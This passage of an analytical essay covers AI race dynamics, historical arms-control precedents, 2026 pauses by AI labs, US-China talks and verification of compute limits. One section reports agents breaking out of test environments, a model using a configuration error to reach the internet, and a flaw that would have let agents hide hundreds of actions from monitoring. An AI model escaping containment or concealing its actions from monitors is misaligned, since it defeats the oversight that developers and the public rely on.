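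This plan addresses the danger of a close race, because a country with a secure lead could slow down without being overtaken. But the deal would take effect only once the lead is secure. Until then, China has reason to attack or catch up, and afterwards the United States has little reason to keep its promises. The plan also depends on researchers having solved the problem of control by then. If they have, and nobody attacks, racing alone could be better for the winner than mutual restraint, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma after all. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore depends on how likely these dangers are, which they don't estimate.

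Mateusz, writing for Convergence Analysis, a research group to which Katzke also belongs, divides the case for the United States racing ahead on AI into four claims: AI can in principle give one superpower a decisive advantage, American dominance would be good for the United States, the country could achieve dominance soon, and racing would still be its best option after rivals reacted. Mateusz doubts that the United States could achieve dominance soon. It was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but still could not impose its will on them. If AI made both superpowers much more dangerous without letting either dominate, they could end up in something like the Cold War, with more destructive weapons and no benefit from having raced.

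### The tragedy of productivity

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, concludes that a race over AI is almost impossible to avoid. He names five conditions that produce what he calls a structural tragedy. The conditions are that there are several independent actors, each can act in a way that harms the others, each benefits from doing so whatever the others do, everyone would be better off if nobody did it, and nobody can easily enforce restraint.

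Dasdan's title comes from a prediction by the economist John Maynard Keynes, who suggested in 1930 that a 15-hour working week would eventually be enough. Output per hour has grown about eightfold since then, yet most people still work at least 1,350 hours a year, compared with the 780 that Keynes's figure implies. Dasdan argues that a company that used its productivity gains to shorten hours would lose ground to competitors that used theirs to expand. He sees the same problem in AI development, and considers it worse there than in nuclear arms control because civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart, inspection is difficult, and the technology is very profitable.

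Dasdan's own evidence on working hours is less bleak than this suggests. Hours in industrial countries fell from over 3,000 a year in 1870 to about 1,800 by 2000, despite competition. He regards European limits on working time as costly and only partly successful, but partly successful limits can still prevent much of the harm.

The most doubtful condition for AI is that racing is the best choice whatever others do, because this assumes that states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they would rather hold back together than race alone, AI development isn't a structural tragedy by his own definition. He gives the security dilemma as an example of such a tragedy, citing a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, but Katzke and Futerman cite the same article for the trust dilemma. Bank runs, another of his examples, also fit the trust dilemma better, since a depositor has no reason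 to rush to withdraw money from a sound bank unless others do. Governments have made such runs much rarer by insuring deposits.

Dasdan also says that in the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This shows how fast competition can increase the use of a weapon, but countries at war have much less to gain from restraint than countries at peace.

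### Verification

States in a trust dilemma still need some reason to believe that their rivals are holding back. Suppose a state thinks its rival is only 40 percent likely to restrain itself, which is below the threshold of 50 percent. An inspection that finds nothing will raise the state's confidence above 50 percent if the inspectors would find a hidden project just over a third of the time. For the state that feared conquest, whose threshold was 92 percent, the inspectors would have to find more than 94 percent of hidden projects.

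Inspection could also sustain an agreement in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that when inspectors catch one side cheating, the other joins the race before the cheat has gained anything. The cheat then gets 2 if caught and 4 if not, while keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating has the lower expected payoff if the chance of being caught is more than half. But catching a cheat a week before it reaches superintelligence may be too late. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly finds that verification slows a race during development but adds instability near the end, when one side might suddenly break out.

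The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove that a country is complying often also reveal its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a treaty on all AI to fail, since armies and businesses use many of the same systems. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence alone, because building it would require enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and countries could keep their military AI at other sites. They concede that such a treaty would become harder to verify if developers learned to split training among many small sites or to use far fewer chips.

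### Many parties

Each additional party gives the others one more reason to worry. Suppose ten parties could build superintelligence and a single racer would be enough to ruin the agreement. If each is 90 percent likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that the other nine all do so is

$$0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

That is below one half, so each would race, even though two parties with the same reliability would both hold back. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would reduce the number that have to trust one another.

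The number of parties depends on the cost of the technology. Katzke and Futerman expect only a few wealthy states to be able to build the first superintelligence, which is reassuring if each can control its own companies. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would let more countries and firms build it over time, so an agreement that works for two governments might not last. Roussel and colleagues model only two states, but expect that adding more would make a joint pause harder to sustain.

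### Domestic politics

A leader may gain most by racing even when the country would do best by holding back. Roussel and colleagues mention the American election cycle, which rewards presidents for results within four years. Suppose two countries are in the trust dilemma described earlier, but each leader personally gains an extra 1.5 from racing, perhaps because it creates jobs before an election or pleases wealthy donors. Racing alone is then worth 4.5 to the leader, more than the 4 from mutual restraint, and a mutual race is worth 3.5 instead of 2. This puts the leaders in a prisoner's dilemma, although their countries are still in a trust dilemma.

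Katzke and Futerman think political will is a bigger obstacle than inspection technology. Leaders have to recognise that a race is dangerous and persuade their rivals that the next government will honour an agreement.

Public pressure can also favour restraint. Suppose voters punished each leader by the same 1.5 for racing. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a leader whose rival held back would then get 3 for holding back and 2.5 for racing, and one whose rival raced would get 1 for holding back and 0.5 for racing. Each leader would therefore do best by holding back, whatever the rival did. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The survey doesn't show how many would vote against a president who raced.

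## Has restraint worked, and is it working now?

People have sometimes agreed to limit a useful or powerful technology even though each of them could gain by ignoring the limit. They have limited nuclear tests, biological weapons, genetic engineering and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Some of these limits held and others failed badly. Whether a limit on AI could hold depends largely on whether others could detect cheating, how much the parties would lose by complying, and how many of them would have to accept it.

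### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to roughly halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments banned them. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol, and production of the chemicals it covers fell by about 99 percent.

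The treaty suited its members unusually well. American officials estimated that its benefits to the United States, mainly from preventing skin cancer, would be more than a hundred times its costs. They also estimated that the country would gain even if it cut CFCs on its own, so restraint was its best choice whatever others did. Poorer countries had less to gain, so richer ones set up a fund to pay for their switch to substitutes. Members also stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so countries that refused to join lost that trade.

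Some factories cheated anyway. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. It took about six years to notice the violation, but the ozone layer is damaged slowly enough that this was not too late.

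### Limits on nuclear testing

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. France began testing in 1960. In September 1961 the Soviet Union started a new series of tests, which included the largest bomb ever exploded, and the United States resumed testing within weeks.

In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, all of which they could detect from far away. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it hardly slowed the arms race, because weapon designers moved their tests underground. Well over half of all nuclear tests took place after 1963. France and China refused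 to sign and continued testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it first have not done so. Even so, between the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the end of 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a bomb. A worldwide network of sensors detected North Korea's first test, in 2006, though the explosion was smaller than a kiloton. American officials have accused Russia and China of secret tests too small for the network to identify. Governments have mostly followed a treaty that does not yet bind them. They can detect any large test, and the older nuclear powers had already learned most of what they needed from earlier tests.

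### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned such weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet programme.

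In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe them. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after two of its senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. Cheating was easy to hide because a weapons plant and a vaccine factory use much the same equipment.

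The United States gave up little, since it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Soviet leaders evidently thought they would give up more, and some believed the Americans were cheating too. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets. Most members seem to have obeyed the convention, but a single large violator could have killed millions of people.

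### The Asilomar moratorium

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared someone might accidentally create a dangerous germ. Scientists apparently complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments.

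The pause delayed most researchers by only a few months. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and a scientist who broke the rules could not easily publish the results, which removed the main reason for doing the work. Commercial competition soon made compliance harder. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the American authorities had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material. By then the experiments were starting to look safer than biologists had feared, and the authorities relaxed the rules over the next few years.

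### Why some limits held

| Agreement | Could others detect cheating? | Cost of restraint | Who had to take part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, though it took years | Low once substitutes existed | A few large producers, later every country | Production fell by about 99% |
| Limits on nuclear tests | Yes, except for very small tests | Low, especially for countries that had already tested | A handful of nuclear powers | Atmospheric tests ended by 1980, but underground tests continued into the 1990s |
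| Biological Weapons Convention | Rarely | Low for the United States, high in the view of Soviet leaders | Any country with modern laboratories | Most members complied, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Asilomar moratorium | Yes, if the cheat published | A few months' delay | A small number of laboratories | Held until safety rules replaced it |

The worst violation occurred where cheating was hardest to detect. But the limits that held also required giving up fairly little, so we can't tell from them whether good inspections would be enough when restraint means giving up a lot. Restraint is harder with AI because companies expect enormous profits from it and governments expect military power. The closest precedent may be the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which was never adopted.

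Four famous cases are also a poor sample, since historians tend to remember dramatic successes and failures. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that restraint is far more common than people assume and usually requires no treaty. Its list of valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, new recreational drugs and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

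Grace's most useful examples are human cloning and the genetic modification of babies, which countries have mostly avoided without an explicit agreement, even though a country might gain by going ahead. After a Chinese scientist edited the genes of babies, a Chinese court sent him to prison. Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses.

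She adds that people can coordinate by recognising their own interests, which is why nobody needs a treaty against eating sand. If a particular kind of AI would probably kill its makers, building it is equally pointless for them, and the task is to convince them of the danger. This answers the claim that competition makes every technology inevitable, but it is less helpful if the makers think the risk is small or if most of the harm would fall on other people.

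Many of the technologies in Grace's examples were also delayed in only some countries. While Germany closed its nuclear power stations, China was building dozens. Such a delay may still be worthwhile if a few extra years would make AI safer, but it would not stop a determined rival from going ahead. Few of the technologies on her list offered a government a chance to dominate its enemies, and restraint has been hardest with those that did, such as nuclear weapons.

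### Pauses by AI companies in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities. Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, but no law or contract enforced it.

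The companies did pause that summer, after their own agents had broken out of test environments. In August, OpenAI suspended part of its most advanced training for two weeks and moved resources to safety work (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

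OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In a separate review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

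These pauses disprove the claim that a leading company can never risk stopping. But OpenAI's two pauses add up to less than four weeks, and each company decided for itself when to start again. The companies also had selfish reasons to stop, since a model that breaks into other people's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and drives away customers. Restraint was in their own interest even if nobody else joined in, as it was for the United States with CFCs. It is much less certain that a company would pause for a year to reduce a danger that fell mostly on other people.

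Amodei called for something closer to that in his 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, whose company also builds advanced AI, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

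Anthropic's two positions are consistent if it sees the race as a trust dilemma. In February it said it would not hold back alone unless it was well ahead, and in September it said it would like everyone to hold back together. Evaluators could help by telling each company what the others are doing. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that evaluators can get the access they would need, though rivals would learn less from a report as heavily redacted as that one. Coordinating the pace would be harder, partly because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so the companies might need a government's permission.

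### The White House accord

The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. At the event the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

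The one-page accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to check that the company fixes problems. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* notes that none of this is legally enforceable and that the government still relies on the companies' assurances about their own systems. Trump has called the accord morally binding.

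Voluntary commitments could gain some legal weight indirectly. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that they can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might ask why a company had ignored precautions that its competitors had publicly accepted.

At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form their safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. They also said they would aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can favour a lenient one, and the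 accord covers how safely companies run their systems, not how quickly they improve them.

### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026, after a break of about two years. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI by November. Trump also ruled out slowing down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and would keep its lead.

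Before the leaders met again in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would involve sharing methods for testing AI and opening a direct line for warnings about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

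Such an agreement would extend one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi said that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The new agreement could make an accidental war less likely while leaving both countries free to build more capable AI. Bessent said it would not affect their competition for supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi spoke more generally, calling for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

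Neither government appears to have published an agreed text, and verifying compliance with one would be difficult. An inspector could count missiles, but whether a drone waits for a person's approval may depend on a few lines of software that its owner could change in minutes.

Rivalry over computer chips continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries, and China objected. Yet Trump said afterwards that he and Xi both wanted AI regulations, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. The two leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

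| Step in 2026 | Who took it | Legally binding? | Checked by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pauses | OpenAI and Anthropic, each alone | No | No full check |
| Promise to admit evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | No | The evaluators would do the checking |
| White House accord | Six companies and the US government | No | By auditors whom the companies hire |
| Human control of military AI | The United States and China | No published text | No |

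The 1958 pause in nuclear testing was similar. It was voluntary, had no inspections, and collapsed within three years. But it gave the governments time to negotiate, and a treaty followed in 1963.

### Checking an agreement on computing power

Most proposals for verifying a limit on AI focus on computing power, because training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than software. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and divides verification into monitoring the chips that countries declare, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding hidden chips.

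They think inspectors could monitor declared chips reliably. A country would gather its chips in known data centres, where inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power meters would show how it was using them. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training job to see whether it gave the same result. If doubts remained, they could cut the building's power.

Some of these methods are closer to being usable than others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes on-site inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of staff and can't monitor continuously. The most thorough audits, which would combine surprise visits with destroying sample chips to examine them, are not yet feasible. Rivals also need measuring equipment that neither side can tamper with. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to solve this by recording the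 data that enters and leaves a group of computers, without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands alone makes the machines needed to print them, and three companies produce the special memory they use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that governments could practise tracking chips by enforcing existing export controls. For example, a seller might ask a customer to return certain chips at short notice, which the customer could not do if it had smuggled them abroad.

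Hidden chips are the greatest difficulty. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, but it located data centres holding only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further searching. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 such chips has cooling units like those of a supermarket or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

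How much this matters depends on the limit. The proposals that set a strict cap on training range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ computing operations. If each H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, a hidden site would reach the limit after these times:

| Hidden chips | Limit of $10^{24}$ | Limit of $10^{25}$ | Limit of $10^{27}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
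| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

Inspectors who could find every site with more than 10,000 chips could therefore enforce the highest limit but not the lowest. Better training methods would gradually remove this advantage. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system fell by two-thirds each year, then after four years 10,000 chips could do in about five weeks what now takes them eight years. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, which would make hidden sites harder to find.

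These estimates have large gaps. The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single study, which did not test how well intelligence agencies could find a site or how well a government could hide one. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and respond to a violation. Even so, an AI treaty limited to very large training runs would be easier to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries could violate in buildings that looked like ordinary vaccine factories.

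### Resilience without a slowdown

Some measures would reduce the danger even if no country slowed down. Frelinger and Mueller, two RAND researchers, propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry better able to survive attacks and to develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The goal is to avoid disaster however quickly AGI arrives and whoever builds it first, while keeping as many options open as possible.

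A country that could survive coming second would have less reason to race or attack. In the trust dilemma, a state that feared conquest would hold back only if it was at least 92 percent confident that its rival would too. If stronger defences reduced the loss it would suffer by holding back alone from 12 to 3, it would need only 75 percent confidence.

The strategy's great advantage is that a country can begin alone, without trusting anyone. Protected power grids, computer networks that work after an attack, and stocks of medicines would also be useful in other emergencies. But a rival may struggle to tell some defences from preparations for war. And resilience against foreign weapons would do little to help people who lost their jobs, or to protect against an AI system that escaped the control of the country that built it.

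### The price of delay

Slowing AI could also cost lives by delaying new medicines. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a fraction $f$ of those deaths, and slowing down postponed the whole improvement by $d$ years. The number of additional deaths would be

$$60\text{ million} \times f \times d$$

If AI could prevent 10 percent of all deaths, each year of delay means 6 million deaths that it could have prevented. If it could prevent half, the number is 30 million.

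The estimate assumes that the number of deaths would otherwise stay constant and that new treatments would reach patients equally quickly with or without the delay. It also assumes that a year's delay in AI delays medicine by a full year, which is probably too pessimistic. Researchers could still use smaller systems to design drugs if only the largest general-purpose ones were limited, and clinical trials would take time either way.

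A pause might still save more lives than it loses. With eight billion people alive, a one-year pause that caused 6 million deaths would break even if it lowered the risk of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points. A pause that caused 30 million deaths would have to lower it by about 0.4 points. At 6 million deaths a year, a 30-year delay would have to lower it by more than 2 points, so someone who thinks the total risk is only 1 percent could not justify the delay by this count. People who also count future generations would accept longer delays. But if a pause did nothing to make AI safer, all the deaths it caused would be avoidable.

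One of Grace's own examples shows how caution can go wrong. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide, or 15 million over 30 years. The ban can't have caused all of these deaths, because developing a vaccine takes time and no vaccine reaches everyone. No strep A vaccine had reached the market even by 2025, two decades after the ban ended. But the ban may have led to many deaths, among people who could not know that a vaccine might have saved them.

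### Power for the enforcers

Enforcing a limit would give whoever enforces it a great deal of power. Under the strictest plans that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, every advanced AI chip would sit in a monitored building, and officials could turn off any of the chips. One proposal would monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips. Two ordinary servers can hold 16, so inspectors would have to visit universities and small companies as well as giant data centres. Other plans include tracking where AI researchers work.

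A government could use such powers to spy on competitors or shut down its critics' computers. An agency allowed to continue research while everyone else stopped could gain the monopoly the treaty was supposed to prevent. Requiring several countries to approve each shutdown would limit such abuse, but it would also let any one of them protect a cheater. The danger is smaller if the limit applies only to a few dozen enormous sites, and it grows as better methods make it possible to build powerful AI at smaller ones.

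### An advantage for those who refuse

A country or company that ignores the limit could overtake those that respect it. If Trump was right in September that the United States was at least a year ahead of China, American companies could pause for several months and still lead. A two-year American pause that China ignored would probably put China ahead. It could also cause the sudden shift in power that makes preventive war most tempting.

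The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that refused to join, and an AI treaty could do the same with chips. If it included the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, it could deny most advanced chips to countries outside it. But using chip exports as leverage in the meantime encourages China to make its own. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy because they were developing replacements, which he thought were many years behind. Once those replacements were good enough, China would lose much less by refusing to join.

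A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. If companies stopped training larger models for two years while the number of AI chips doubled each year, they would have four times as much computing power when they resumed, so the dangerous jump that the pause had postponed would be bigger. To avoid this, a pause agreement would have to limit the production of chips as well as their use, or raise the cap on training gradually when the pause ended.
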